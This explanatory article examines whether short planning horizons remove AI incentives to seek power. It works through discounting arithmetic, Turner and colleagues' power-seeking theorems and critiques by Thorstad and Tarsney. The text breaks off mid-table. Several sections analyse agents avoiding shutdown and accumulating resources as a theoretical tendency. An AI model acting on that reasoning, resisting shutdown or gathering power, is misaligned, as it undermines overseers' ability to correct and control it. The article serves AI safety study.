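# Whether short planning horizons remove incentives to seek power

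## What a planning horizon is and why it might limit power-seeking

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company, or a piece of software. Its planning horizon is how far ahead it looks when weighing the consequences of an action. A commuter choosing a route considers the next hour, while a forester planting oaks considers the next century. People who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) care about horizons because of an old worry that capable machines would try to gain power over their surroundings, and over people, almost regardless of the goal their designers gave them.

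The worry about power-seeking rests on a thesis called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, because some means are useful for most goals. The usual examples are money, computing power, access to other systems and staying in operation. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, take the thesis from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and treat power-seeking as one instance of it. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Having money increases a person's power in this sense, and being physically restrained greatly reduces it. They measure power with a number, POWER, which averages the best value an agent could reach from a given position over many possible goals. An agent that wants only to prove theorems has a reason to want more computers, even if it has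 no human lust for power.

Power of this kind is a means, though, and its benefits tend to come late. Acquiring a data centre takes time that the agent could have spent proving theorems, and the data centre doesn't help it prove any until the agent has put it to work. Suppose an agent gives no weight to anything that happens more than a few minutes from now. The work of acquiring power falls within those minutes and the benefit comes after them, so the agent would seem to have no reason to seek power, however capable it is and however badly its designers chose its goal. The idea is attractive for safety because it requires only that the goal be short-term, whatever its content.

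### Discounting and deadlines

Most of the formal work on the question comes from reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's standard model, the Markov decision process. The model has a set of states (the position of a car, the health of a patient) and a set of actions (a direction to drive in, a drug to prescribe). For each action in each state, it specifies the probability of reaching each possible next state and a reward, which is a number the agent receives for taking that action there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in every state. Its value is the total reward it brings on average, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any starting state.

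If the future has no end, the total may be infinite, and then it cannot rank policies. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for every step of delay:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value, and a reward fifty steps away for about 0.5%. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. This is the extreme case of myopia, in which an agent gives no weight to consequences beyond a short horizon.

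A reward of 1 at every step for ever has a discounted sum of 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Chen and colleagues call this quantity by its common name, the effective horizon. It measures the length of a discounted horizon in steps, but only roughly, since at γ = 0.9 the first ten steps carry only about 65 per cent of the total weight. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* instead uses the half-life, the delay after which a reward has lost half its weight, which is between six and seven steps for the same agent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the number of steps that contain all but a chosen fraction ε of the weight. With ε at one per cent and γ = 0.9, that is 44 steps.

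So the same agent has a horizon of 7, 10 or 44 steps depending on the convention, and the weight it gives later rewards never falls to zero. A reward of 200 fifty steps away still narrowly outweighs a reward of 1 now. A large enough reward can therefore affect a discounting agent's choices even when it is far in the future.

A finite horizon is stricter than discounting because the agent counts rewards for a fixed number of steps, H, and is indifferent to anything later. To find the optimal policy, one sets the value of every state after step H to zero and works backwards. *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the best action in a given state then generally depends on how many steps remain. The agent may therefore invest early and stop as the deadline nears, whereas an agent with a constant discount factor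 can treat the same state the same way at every step.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives two reasons to discount future rewards besides keeping the sums finite. It may be possible to invest a reward that arrives early, and the process may break down at any step with probability 1−γ, as when a robot fails. In the second case, 1/(1−γ) is the agent's expected lifetime in steps. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) converts this into clock time. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to about two seconds. A horizon of a hundred steps is a hundred days for an agent that acts once a day, but a fraction of a second for one that acts every millisecond. Only the length in clock time can be compared with the time it takes to hire people or buy hardware.

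### Grab or build

A small example shows how an agent's horizon determines whether it seeks power. The agent chooses once between grabbing and building. If it grabs, it immediately enters a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. If it builds, it gets no reward for one step, then enters a state that gives 2 per step forever. Building represents acquiring power, because the agent gives up reward now to get twice as much per step later.

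With a discount factor of γ, grabbing is worth 1/(1−γ). Building is worth 2γ/(1−γ), because its rewards are twice as large but start one step later. Building is therefore worth more when γ is greater than 1/2. With a finite horizon of H steps, grabbing is worth H and building is worth 2(H−1), so building is worth more only when H is greater than 2.

| Horizon | Grab | Build | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
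| H = 1 | 1 | 0 | Grab |
| H = 2 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| H = 3 | 3 | 4 | Build |
| H = 10 | 10 | 18 | Build |
| γ = 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.67 | Grab |
| γ = 0.5 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| γ = 0.9 | 10 | 18 | Build |

The rows for H = 10 and γ = 0.9 agree exactly because, on the breakdown reading, the agent's average lifetime is ten steps in both cases. Only the average matters, since building yields 2 for every step the agent survives after its first. When building takes longer than one step, the two kinds of horizon give different results, and the general break-even formula depends on both the length of the delay and the size of the gain.

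The example simplifies in two ways. First, it has a single reward function, whereas power is a matter of many goals. A machine that doubles the output of one product is power in the relevant sense only if it would also help with most other things the agent might have wanted, though the arithmetic of delay is the same either way. Second, lengthening the horizon in the example can only favour building, but a longer horizon does not always have such a simple effect. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two similar choices. In one, the preferred branch switches at γ = 0.5, much as in the example. In the other, the right-hand branch pays 0, then 50, then −50, which makes it worth 50γ − 50γ², and the agent takes it only at intermediate values of γ. A very short-sighted agent gives the gain almost no weight, while a very far-sighted one counts the later loss almost in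 full. If grabbing power brings a penalty later on, the agent most drawn to it may therefore be one with an intermediate horizon.

Heavier discounting also removes the incentive to prepare in more complex simulations. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares two kinds of planner on problems where it helps to gather information before committing. One planner maximizes only reward, while the other also gets credit for reducing its uncertainty. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the information-seeking planner's success rate was 7 percentage points higher on a diagnosis task and 22 points higher on a task of choosing between uncertain payoffs. At γ = 0.9, both planners became effectively myopic and behaved identically. These are toy problems, and information is at most a mild form of power, but the argument that short horizons limit power-seeking relies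 on the same mechanism. Discounting shrinks the value of later steps until a preparatory step that benefits them is no longer worthwhile.

### Four lengths of time that share a name

"Horizon" gets used for at least four different things, and an argument about one of them often slides into a conclusion about another.

The discussion so far has been about the horizon of the goal, which is how far ahead the agent cares about consequences. In the formal model, this horizon is part of the problem itself, because γ or H helps determine which policy is optimal. In the grab-or-build example, raising γ from 0.4 to 0.6 changes which option the agent prefers, even though the rewards stay the same.

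Search depth is the number of steps a planner simulates before it acts. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) describes planners that consider only action sequences of some length W, and defines a problem's effective planning window as the smallest W that still yields optimal policies. This window can be far shorter than the goal's horizon. For example, an agent with γ = 0.9 may have learned from experience that the state with a reward of 1 per step is worth 10 and the state with a reward of 2 per step is worth 20. If it looks one step ahead, it values grabbing at 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and building at 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, so it builds. It searches only one step, but its estimates of what each state is worth include rewards from many later steps.

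Engineers sometimes shorten a planner's horizon for reasons unrelated to safety. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the planner a smaller discount factor than the one used to judge its results, because a learned model of the world contains errors and these affect a far-sighted planner more. For a set of random problems with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99, a theoretical bound on the planner's losses was lowest at a planning discount of 0 when the model was based on fewer than 50,000 samples. With more than 900,000 samples, it was lowest at the full 0.99. *POMRL* (2022) also finds that the best planning horizon lengthens as data accumulates. Designers who shorten the horizon for this reason would probably lengthen it as their models improve.

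A training episode is the period of interaction over which a training procedure adds up a learning system's rewards and uses the total to adjust the system. It may be one game, one conversation or one attempt at a programming problem. The length of the episodes used in training does not settle which outcomes the trained system cares about. Training on ten-minute episodes might produce an agent that gives no weight to anything after ten minutes, or one with a beyond-episode goal, which is a goal about what happens after the episode ends. Some authors obscure this distinction by using "episodic" and "finite-horizon" as synonyms.

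The length of a task is separate from how far ahead an agent's goals extend. A thermostat keeps a building warm for thirty years by reacting to the present temperature, and someone on a five-minute errand to fetch coffee may have plans that extend to retirement. Long tasks do, however, put pressure on designers to build agents with long-term goals.

The claim that short horizons remove the incentive to seek power depends on the system's goal having a short horizon. Shallow search, short episodes and short tasks are relevant only to the extent that they give some reason to think the goal's horizon is short too.

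### Time to gain power and time to use it

In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what has to be true of an AI system before it would seek power in ways its designers did not intend. Power here includes resources, freedom, survival, protection from modification and social influence. Part of his answer is that the system must care at least a little about causing some outcome in the world, and that its concern for consequences must have an "adequate time horizon". The horizon must be long enough for the system to gain power and then use it to pursue that outcome.

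His example is a coding task due in ten minutes. Hacking into a large amount of extra computing power might help in principle, but there may not be enough time to do it. In an earlier version of the argument, the system has to get coffee within five minutes. If it cannot take over the world in that time, then taking over the world would not help it get the coffee.

Carlsmith gives no general figure for how long a planning horizon must be to motivate power-seeking, because the answer depends on how fast a system can get power and use it. He expects many of the most dangerous forms of power-seeking, those aimed at large amounts of resources, to take "a decent amount of patience", and by default he has in mind systems that pursue real-world objectives over more than, say, a month. He also doubts that there is much commercial demand for AI that optimises over an unbounded future. Many useful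 tasks are short, though some take years, such as helping a company to grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio. A long horizon could also arise unintentionally. For example, a system trained to be harmless might develop a notion of harmlessness that includes harm in the distant future.

The planning-horizon condition applies to power sought as a means to other goals. Carlsmith allows that training might lead a system to value power for its own sake, because power had been useful and training reinforced pursuing it. He rightly sets that case aside as a different argument, since a system that values having power doesn't need more time to use it.

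Meeting the condition also doesn't determine whether an agent will seek power. Carlsmith treats it as one of several prerequisites, and the system's incentives as a whole must still favour the attempt, given the chance of failure, what the system would have to do along the way and how good its best alternative is. In the grab-or-build example, an agent with two steps left meets the condition because it has time to build and then use what it has built. But it gains nothing by building, because the doubled reward in the second step only makes up for the reward it gave up in the first. Building increases its total reward only if it has at least three steps left.

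## What the power-seeking theorems say at different discount rates

The agent in grab-or-build had one fixed reward function, so its behavior depended only on its horizon, but instrumental convergence is a claim about many goals. To study it, Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed, vary the reward function, and ask which actions are optimal for most of the reward functions an agent might have. They consider the whole range of discount factors γ from 0 to 1, and what they can prove depends heavily on the value of γ.

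### POWER as an average over goals

POWER starts from the best value an agent can reach from a state, averaged over many reward functions. Write V(s, γ) for that best value from state s under one reward function R. Turner and colleagues correct the average of V in two ways. They subtract the reward for the state the agent already occupies, since it has no control over that, and they rescale the rest, which would otherwise tend to grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

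POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × the average over R of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

POWER is on the same scale as the reward for a single step, so if every state's reward is between 0 and 1, POWER is too.

Three states from the paper's running example show how the measure behaves. Each state's reward is an independent random draw, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely, so the rewards are "independent and identically distributed" (IID). One draw averages 1/2, and the higher of two draws averages 2/3.

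At a dead end, the agent can only stay where it is and collect the same reward for ever, so the state's POWER is 1/2. If the agent can either stay or move to one neighbouring state and stay there, it picks the state with the higher reward, which gives a POWER of 2/3. Neither value depends on the discount factor.

At the intermediate state, the agent can stay or visit a neighbouring state that it must leave after one step. The intermediate state gives reward a and the neighbour gives reward b. If b is larger, the best plan is to alternate between them, starting with the neighbour, for a discounted average reward of (b + γa)/(1+γ). If a is larger, the best plan is to stay, for an average of a. In both cases the average equals (max(a, b) + γa)/(1+γ), and its mean over the draws of a and b is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ).

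| State | γ near 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Intermediate | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Two lasting options | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

POWER does not always rise with the planning horizon, and at the intermediate state it falls. An extremely short-sighted agent has as much POWER there as at the state with two lasting options, because it cares only about the next step and can choose the better of two rewards from either state. A more far-sighted agent also counts the steps on which it has to go back.

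Turner and colleagues then say that one action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. By this definition, even staying alive with a few options open counts as power-seeking relative to dying.

### What "most reward functions" means

POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the only reward function gives a reward of 1 at the dead end and 0 elsewhere, the dead end has the highest POWER of any state. A general claim that most reward functions favor power-seeking therefore needs a definition of "most" that doesn't depend on someone's choice of which goals are likely.

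The solution is to take any reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the game ends when a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. If death has a utility of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, a rational player runs into the ghost. But there are six ways to assign these utilities to the three endings. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so a rational player survives under four of the six assignments. The same is true for any three distinct numbers.

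Formally, an inequality holds "for most" if, in every set of shuffled reward functions, at least as many members satisfy it strictly as satisfy its strict reverse. The same definition applies to shuffled probability distributions over reward functions. It allows ties, so "most" is weaker here than in ordinary English. The main results include an extra condition under which the majority is strict for some distributions, including every continuous and bounded IID distribution.

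The theorems count every permutation of a reward function equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some of these reward functions than others. This matters when critics ask what the theorems predict about real systems.

### With no weight on the future

Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states and treat γ = 0 as a limit, so an agent at γ = 0 moves to whichever next state has the highest reward. If the rewards are IID and the environment is deterministic, meaning that each action has one certain result, then every reachable next state is equally likely to be the best, however many other states it leads to. They argue this informally and add that such statements are provable. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, an informal summary that a later post has replaced, likewise concludes that there is no instrumental convergence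 for IID rewards in deterministic environments.

Determinism matters because averaging over possible outcomes makes extreme expected rewards rarer. Suppose two actions each lead to a different state with certainty, and a third leads to one of two other states with equal probability. If the states' rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, the third action is best with probability 7/24, or about 29%, instead of the one third it would have if its outcome were also certain. Rewards therefore tend to favor the deterministic actions even at γ = 0, but this is because their outcomes are predictable and has nothing to do with power.

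The neutrality is also between individual next states, not between groups of them. If one of five available moves leads to shutdown, a completely myopic agent with IID rewards survives the next step four times out of five, but only because it survives in four of the five possible next states. It is just as likely to move to a state from which shutdown is certain to follow as to any other next state.

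### Between 0 and 1

Once later steps have some weight, a state's value includes what the agent can do from there. Turner and colleagues use symmetries to compare the possible futures from two states across all reward functions. They represent each plan by the discounted time the agent would spend in each state while following it. They then consider the plans from the second state that could be uniquely best for some reward function. The first state offers at least as many options as the second if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns all of these plans into plans available from the first.

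Under that condition, proposition 6.6 shows that the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward functions, at every γ from 0 to 1. Proposition 6.9 extends this result to actions. It applies when the agent can reach the states that follow each of two actions only by taking that action now. If the plans that begin with one action include a relabelled copy of the plans that begin with the other, then the first action is optimal for most reward functions. If the first action also has an option outside that copy that is uniquely best for some reward function, the tendency is strict for γ strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes 0 and so fits the neutrality described above.

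These propositions cover short-sighted agents as well as far-sighted ones, so they seem to count against the idea that short horizons remove the incentive to seek power. But the symmetry they require is hard to satisfy, as the paper points out, because the copy has to match step by step. If one branch reaches its options a step later than the other, swapping labels cannot make the two branches match.

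Acquiring power nearly always involves such a delay. In a variant of grab-or-build, grabbing leads straight to one final state, while building leads through a construction state to a choice of three. The agent stays in the final state it reaches. Building gives the agent more final states to choose from, but no plan that starts by building reaches one in a single step, so proposition 6.9 doesn't apply.

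For uniform IID rewards one can work out the answer directly. Let g be the reward of the grab state, c that of the construction state, and m the largest of the three rewards on offer after building. Building is better when

(1−γ)c + γm > g

Since g is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the probability that it falls below the left-hand side is the average of the left-hand side. The average of c is 1/2 and the average of m is 3/4, so building is optimal with probability

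(1−γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

That is 50% at γ = 0, 52.5% at γ = 0.1, 72.5% at γ = 0.9 and 75% at γ = 1. In this example the tendency to build exists at every positive discount factor but is slight for a short-sighted agent. The theorems establish the direction of a tendency where their conditions hold, but not how its strength changes with γ, which matters a great deal for an argument about short horizons.

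### With no discounting at all

At γ = 1, Turner and colleagues consider agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. Rewards from any finite period don't affect this average, so it depends only on the pattern the agent eventually settles into, such as staying in one state or going round a cycle. The paper represents each pattern by the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state.

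The symmetry requirement becomes much easier to meet, because only the final patterns have to match and the routes to them can differ. Theorem 6.13 applies when one set of final patterns contains a relabelled copy of another, and the two sets share no states with the remaining patterns that could be best for some reward function. For most reward functions, the agent is then at least as likely to end up in the larger set. In the variant of grab-or-build, building can lead to three final states and grabbing to only one, so building is optimal for three times as many reward functions as grabbing.

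Corollary 6.14 applies this to any state in which an agent can remain for ever. For most reward functions, the best such state is a different one. Models of real tasks often represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, so for most reward functions an agent that maximises average reward avoids shutdown. In Pac-Man, moving towards the ghost leads immediately to a single "game over" screen, while other moves keep thousands of final states within reach. This result comes from the structure of the maze, so it holds even without the game's own scoring.

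These results depend heavily on the absence of discounting. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* points out that if an agent faces shutdown unless it takes preventive action, then far-sighted agents tend to take that action no matter how complex it is. An agent with no discounting (γ = 1) would spend a million years on defences to get a slightly better average reward afterwards. Few real goals call for that much patience, and those with a fixed deadline do not.

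Turner and colleagues extend the result to discount factors slightly below 1 by proving that POWER changes continuously with γ. An action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 under a given distribution of rewards therefore also does so at all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. How close they must be depends on the environment and the rewards, so the proof gives no universal threshold. The result is also about which actions lead to high POWER, whereas predicting behaviour requires knowing which actions are optimal. Turner and colleagues leave the connection between the two near γ = 1 to future work.

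The variant of grab-or-build shows how much the first gap can matter. If construction takes n steps, each with its own random reward, the probability that building is optimal becomes 1/2 + γⁿ/4.

| Steps of construction | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 72.5% | 74.8% | 75% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 58.7% | 72.6% | 75% |
| 50 | 50.0% | 50.1% | 65.1% | 75% |

At γ = 1 the delay has no effect, but at γ = 0.9, fifty steps of construction reduce the tendency to almost nothing. A discount factor high enough to preserve the tendency to seek one kind of power may therefore be too low for another kind that takes longer to acquire.

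The second gap is real too, because an action can lead to more POWER and still be the wrong choice for most reward functions. In the paper's example at γ = 1, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first state gives access to three final states, and the second to only two of those three. But the first move is optimal with a probability of only one third, because going through the more powerful state is a detour unless the extra final state is the best one. So theorem 6.13 by itself predicts where agents end up, but not which route they take. Turner and colleagues get a prediction about actions when the agent must choose between actions that lead to entirely separate sets of final patterns, which they expect to be fairly common where actions are irreversible.

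### Giving a short-sighted agent far-sighted behaviour

So far a lower discount factor has looked like a reliable way to weaken the tendency towards power. A result in the appendix to the same paper shows that it is reliable only if something else stays fixed. Proposition E.30 concerns two discount factors, γ and γ*, both strictly between 0 and 1. For any reward function R, Turner and colleagues construct another reward function R′ such that an agent with discount factor γ* and rewards R′ has exactly the same optimal policies as an agent with discount factor γ and rewards R:

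R′(s) = V(s, γ) − γ* × (the best average of V(s′, γ) over next states s′)

The construction starts with the value of each state to the far-sighted agent. It subtracts the value of the future from that state, discounted at the short-sighted agent's rate, and uses the remainder as the new reward. The short-sighted agent then assigns each state the same value as the far-sighted agent does, so it makes the same choices.

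Grab-or-build makes a convenient check. At γ = 0.9, building beats grabbing by 18 to 10. Now lower the discount factor to 0.1. With the old rewards the agent would grab, since grabbing is worth about 1.11 and building about 0.22. With the new rewards it builds:

| State | Old reward | Value at γ = 0.9 | New reward | Value at γ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grab state | 1 | 10 | 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 9 | 9/0.9 = 10 |
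| Build step | 0 | 18 | 18 − 0.1 × 20 = 16 | 16 + 0.1 × 20 = 18 |
| Built state | 2 | 20 | 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 18 | 18/0.9 = 20 |

Building still scores higher, 18 to 10, even though the agent now discounts a reward two steps away to one per cent of its value. The agent builds because this preparatory step itself has a reward of 16, which now includes the benefit that used to arrive later.

It follows that any policy that is optimal for a far-sighted agent can also be optimal for a short-sighted one with a suitable reward function. Changing γ between 0 and 1 alters which reward functions motivate a given behaviour, but not which behaviours some reward function can motivate. A low discount factor limits behaviour if the rewards are also restricted, for instance to theorems the agent has proved. If designers may also reward promising intermediate steps, a low discount factor need not limit behaviour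 at all.

This is consistent with the neutrality at γ = 0, because requiring IID rewards makes the reward for a state independent of what the agent can do from there. Proposition E.30 instead constructs rewards that are high in states that lead to valuable ones. Rewarding an agent for visible progress, or for how promising an action looks to an overseer, makes rewards depend on later prospects in much the same way.

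### Local and global power in a maze

Experiments on gridworlds show how the planning horizon affects which positions give an agent more power. A gridworld is a board of square cells on which an agent can stay where it is or move up, down, left or right, unless a wall blocks the move. If each cell's reward is drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, one can compute POWER at every cell for discount factors from 0.01 to 0.99.

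At γ = 0.01, where the agent is short-sighted, POWER in a maze is highest at the junctions, lower in the corridors and lowest at the dead ends. Junctions of the same kind have about the same POWER whether they are at the edge of the maze or in the middle. At γ = 0.99, the highest values are around a few central cells from which no part of the maze is far. The same shift from many local peaks to a few global ones appears on an irregular board of 220 cells.

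The short-sighted pattern arises because, with almost no weight on later steps, POWER is the average of the best reward the agent can reach in one move. The best of k uniform draws from 0 to 1 averages k/(k+1). Counting the cell it is in, the agent can reach two cells from a dead end, three from a corridor and four from a three-way junction, so POWER is about 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80 respectively.

A short-sighted agent choosing between a junction and a dead end usually goes to the cell with the higher reward, even though the junction has more POWER. POWER at a cell measures what an agent could gain after arriving there, and an agent with γ = 0.01 gives that gain only one per cent of its weight when deciding where to go. The junction's advantage in POWER, about 0.13, therefore adds roughly 0.001 to the value of moving there. The rewards of the two cells differ by a third on average, so the junction's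 extra exits change the agent's choice only when the two rewards are almost equal.

For far-sighted agents, POWER is highest at the centre, but it differs little between neighbouring cells. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can step back and forth between two states, the states' POWER differs by at most 1−γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, that limit is 0.01. The differences are small because a patient agent that starts in a poor position can move to a better one. Irreversible moves, such as shutdown, matter much more to far-sighted agents.

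### Agents that don't optimise

The theorems so far concern optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and real AI systems meet neither condition. Turner and Tadepalli drop the requirement of optimality and ask instead whether a decision procedure is retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes, A, to another set, B. In the simplest version, one permutation of the settings turns every case in which the procedure favours A into a case in which it favours B, so most settings, in the same voting sense as before, favour B. If n such permutations exist and they never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

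Procedures that pick an ending at random and procedures that maximise utility both meet the condition when B contains more endings than A. A procedure that always picks the same ending in A doesn't, because changing its settings doesn't change its choice.

These definitions don't include a discount factor. Turner and Tadepalli work through one case with a completely short-sighted agent, which picks its first action in the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge purely for the immediate reward. The agent has five actions, and they show that it is retargetable from "down" to the other four. Most reward functions therefore make it do something other than go down.

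This doesn't mean that a myopic agent tends to seek power. The four other actions are favored because there are four of them, and the result would be the same if all four led to a quick death. For there to be a tendency towards power, B has to contain the outcomes that only a powerful agent can bring about, and the procedure has to respond when the rewards for those outcomes change. In the variant of grab-or-build with three final states behind the construction step, an agent at γ = 1 can be retargeted from grabbing to building in three ways, by swapping the grab state's reward with that of any of the three final states. An agent at γ = 0 ignores those three rewards, so only a swap with the construction state's reward redirects it. The same swap works equally well in the other direction, so neither action is favored. The theorem holds at any horizon, but whether an agent satisfies its condition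 for distant outcomes depends on whether it cares about them.

### From avoiding shutdown to gathering resources

People who cite the power-seeking theorems usually fear an agent that takes resources and control away from humanity, not just one that prefers to stay switched on. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies "tend to seek power by accumulating resources", to the detriment of other agents.

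Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that little supports this conjecture. He separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it, and from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other things. He thinks the theorems support shutdown avoidance, which matters mainly once an agent is already trying to disempower people and they want to stop it.

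Thorstad considers two ways to close the gap. The first is to argue that keeping options open requires as many resources as possible. He replies, drawing on work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that disempowering people might also close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The second is to argue that agents tend to seek POWER. But having POWER only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which is compatible with wanting to help humanity or save the whales.

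Theorem 6.13 partly answers the first point, because it isn't limited to shutdown. It covers resources directly, without a conjecture, if controlling more resources leads irreversibly to a set of final patterns that includes a copy of those the agent could reach without them, and if the theorem's other condition holds. Someone would still have to show that a realistic model of the world has this structure, which the paper doesn't attempt. Thorstad is right that the argument is incomplete as it stands.

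An agent can sometimes avoid shutdown in a single step, as Pac-Man does by turning away from the ghost, but accumulating enough resources to matter usually takes many steps. In the table above, fifty steps of preparation nearly eliminated the tendency at γ = 0.9. A moderately short-sighted agent may therefore have a noticeable reason to resist an imminent shutdown but hardly any reason to accumulate resources. This makes it harder to infer resource accumulation from shutdown avoidance at short horizons than at γ ≈ 1, the case the conjecture addresses.

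Thorstad applies the result about keeping options open to the paper's small environment and concludes that avoiding shutdown tends to be optimal there at any discount rate. But the agent can reach shutdown in one step, while it needs two to reach a state in either room where it can remain. The plans don't match step by step, so the result's condition fails for γ strictly between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues derive shutdown avoidance only for agents that maximise average reward. Thorstad's slip makes the theorems look stronger than they are at short horizons, which if anything helps the side he is arguing against.

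Thorstad's second objection is that the result could be reversed by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the agent can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. A defender of the argument can accept this, but then there is an easy way to make agents harmless. The defender can instead reply that no sensible agent would value a thousand ways of counting sheep independently of one another. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply but points out that it gives up the way of counting states that the argument about shutdown relied on.

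This seems correct, and it shows that the vote is not a probability forecast. The number of states in a model depends partly on how finely the modeller divides up the world. This choice affects the vote most for far-sighted agents, because at γ = 0 with IID rewards the entrance to Dreamland counts as one next state among others, as shutdown did.

Thorstad makes a related complaint about permutations. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down, even though most permutations of those values would have made it do something else. The other permutations would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, but the theorems don't model training, so they can't show whether it could. He compares the agent to a person who helps an old lady across the street. Many crimes are possible, but that doesn't make it a matter of luck that this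 person doesn't value robbing her.

Turner and colleagues concede part of this in advance. They present the tendency as what one should expect of an arbitrary reward function without other information, and they note that designers usually try to specify good ones, though this may be hard. They also state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The results still support the more modest conclusion that an agent with no discounting will accept shutdown only if its rewards are of a fairly particular kind, so somebody has to get them right. The complaint also applies to short-sighted agents. Although no next state is favoured when rewards are IID, a particular myopic agent may still be unsafe, because its actual reward function may be one that rewards acquiring power immediately.

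Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that the theorems assume an agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, with each step contributing separately. Many goals don't have that form. A novelist, for example, may want a book to be good as a whole, which isn't the same as adding up how good each page is. A result that depends on this assumption gives only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of final goals. Tarsney still thinks there is something right about the thesis, and he reads Thorstad's (2024) critique as exposing a lack of support for it rather than making a case against it.

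His alternative has no discount factor. An agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome, and its utility function ranks only final outcomes. He concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in this setting, but that ranking an agent's options by power often requires knowing something about what the agent wants.

The planning horizon still matters without a discount factor. An agent in such a tree is indifferent to the length of the path unless the outcomes include the time, and in that respect it resembles the agent at γ = 1. A tree for an agent that cares only about the next ten minutes would end after ten minutes, so power that the agent could use only later would not improve any outcome in the tree. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of attaining absolute or near-absolute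 power. On Carlsmith's account, an agent would normally need some patience in those cases.

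## When acquiring power pays back before the deadline

The power-seeking theorems mostly establish the direction of a tendency. In an example from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), even which of two moves seeks more POWER depends on the discount factor γ, and the answer reverses between γ near 0 and γ near 1. With a single fixed reward function, one can ask more exactly how long an agent's horizon must be before acquiring power is worth the time it takes.

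### The break-even horizon

Grab-or-build is easy to generalise. The agent earns 1 per step if it works on its task. Alternatively, it can spend k steps acquiring power, earning nothing, and then earn m per step, where m is greater than 1. The figures that follow are illustrative and do not come from any real AI system.

Over a finite horizon of H steps, getting on with the task yields H and acquiring power yields m(H−k). Acquiring power therefore pays when

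H > mk/(m−1)

The right-hand side, k + k/(m−1), is the break-even horizon. The agent spends k steps acquiring power, then needs another k/(m−1) steps to recover the k units of reward it gave up, at m−1 extra units per step. If acquiring power takes ten steps and doubles the agent's output, the horizon must exceed 20 steps. If it multiplies output by ten, the horizon must exceed about 11. However large the gain, the horizon must be longer than ten steps, because otherwise the agent reaches the deadline before it can use the power.

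Small gains are worth pursuing only over a much longer horizon. A 10 per cent improvement that takes ten steps to arrange is worthwhile only if the horizon is longer than 110 steps. An agent that already achieves 90 per cent of its maximum has little to gain from power, and would benefit from acquiring it only if its horizon were more than ten times the acquisition time.

With a discount factor of γ, the agent compares 1/(1−γ) with mγᵏ/(1−γ), so acquiring power pays when

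mγᵏ > 1

If power doubles the agent's output, this means the agent must finish acquiring it within the half-life of its discounting. It will spend up to 6 steps doing so at γ = 0.9, and up to 68 at γ = 0.99. The table gives the longest worthwhile acquisition phase, in steps, for two finite horizons and for the discount factors with the same effective horizons.

| Output multiplied by | H = 10 | γ = 0.9 | H = 100 | γ = 0.99 |
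|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 49 | 68 |
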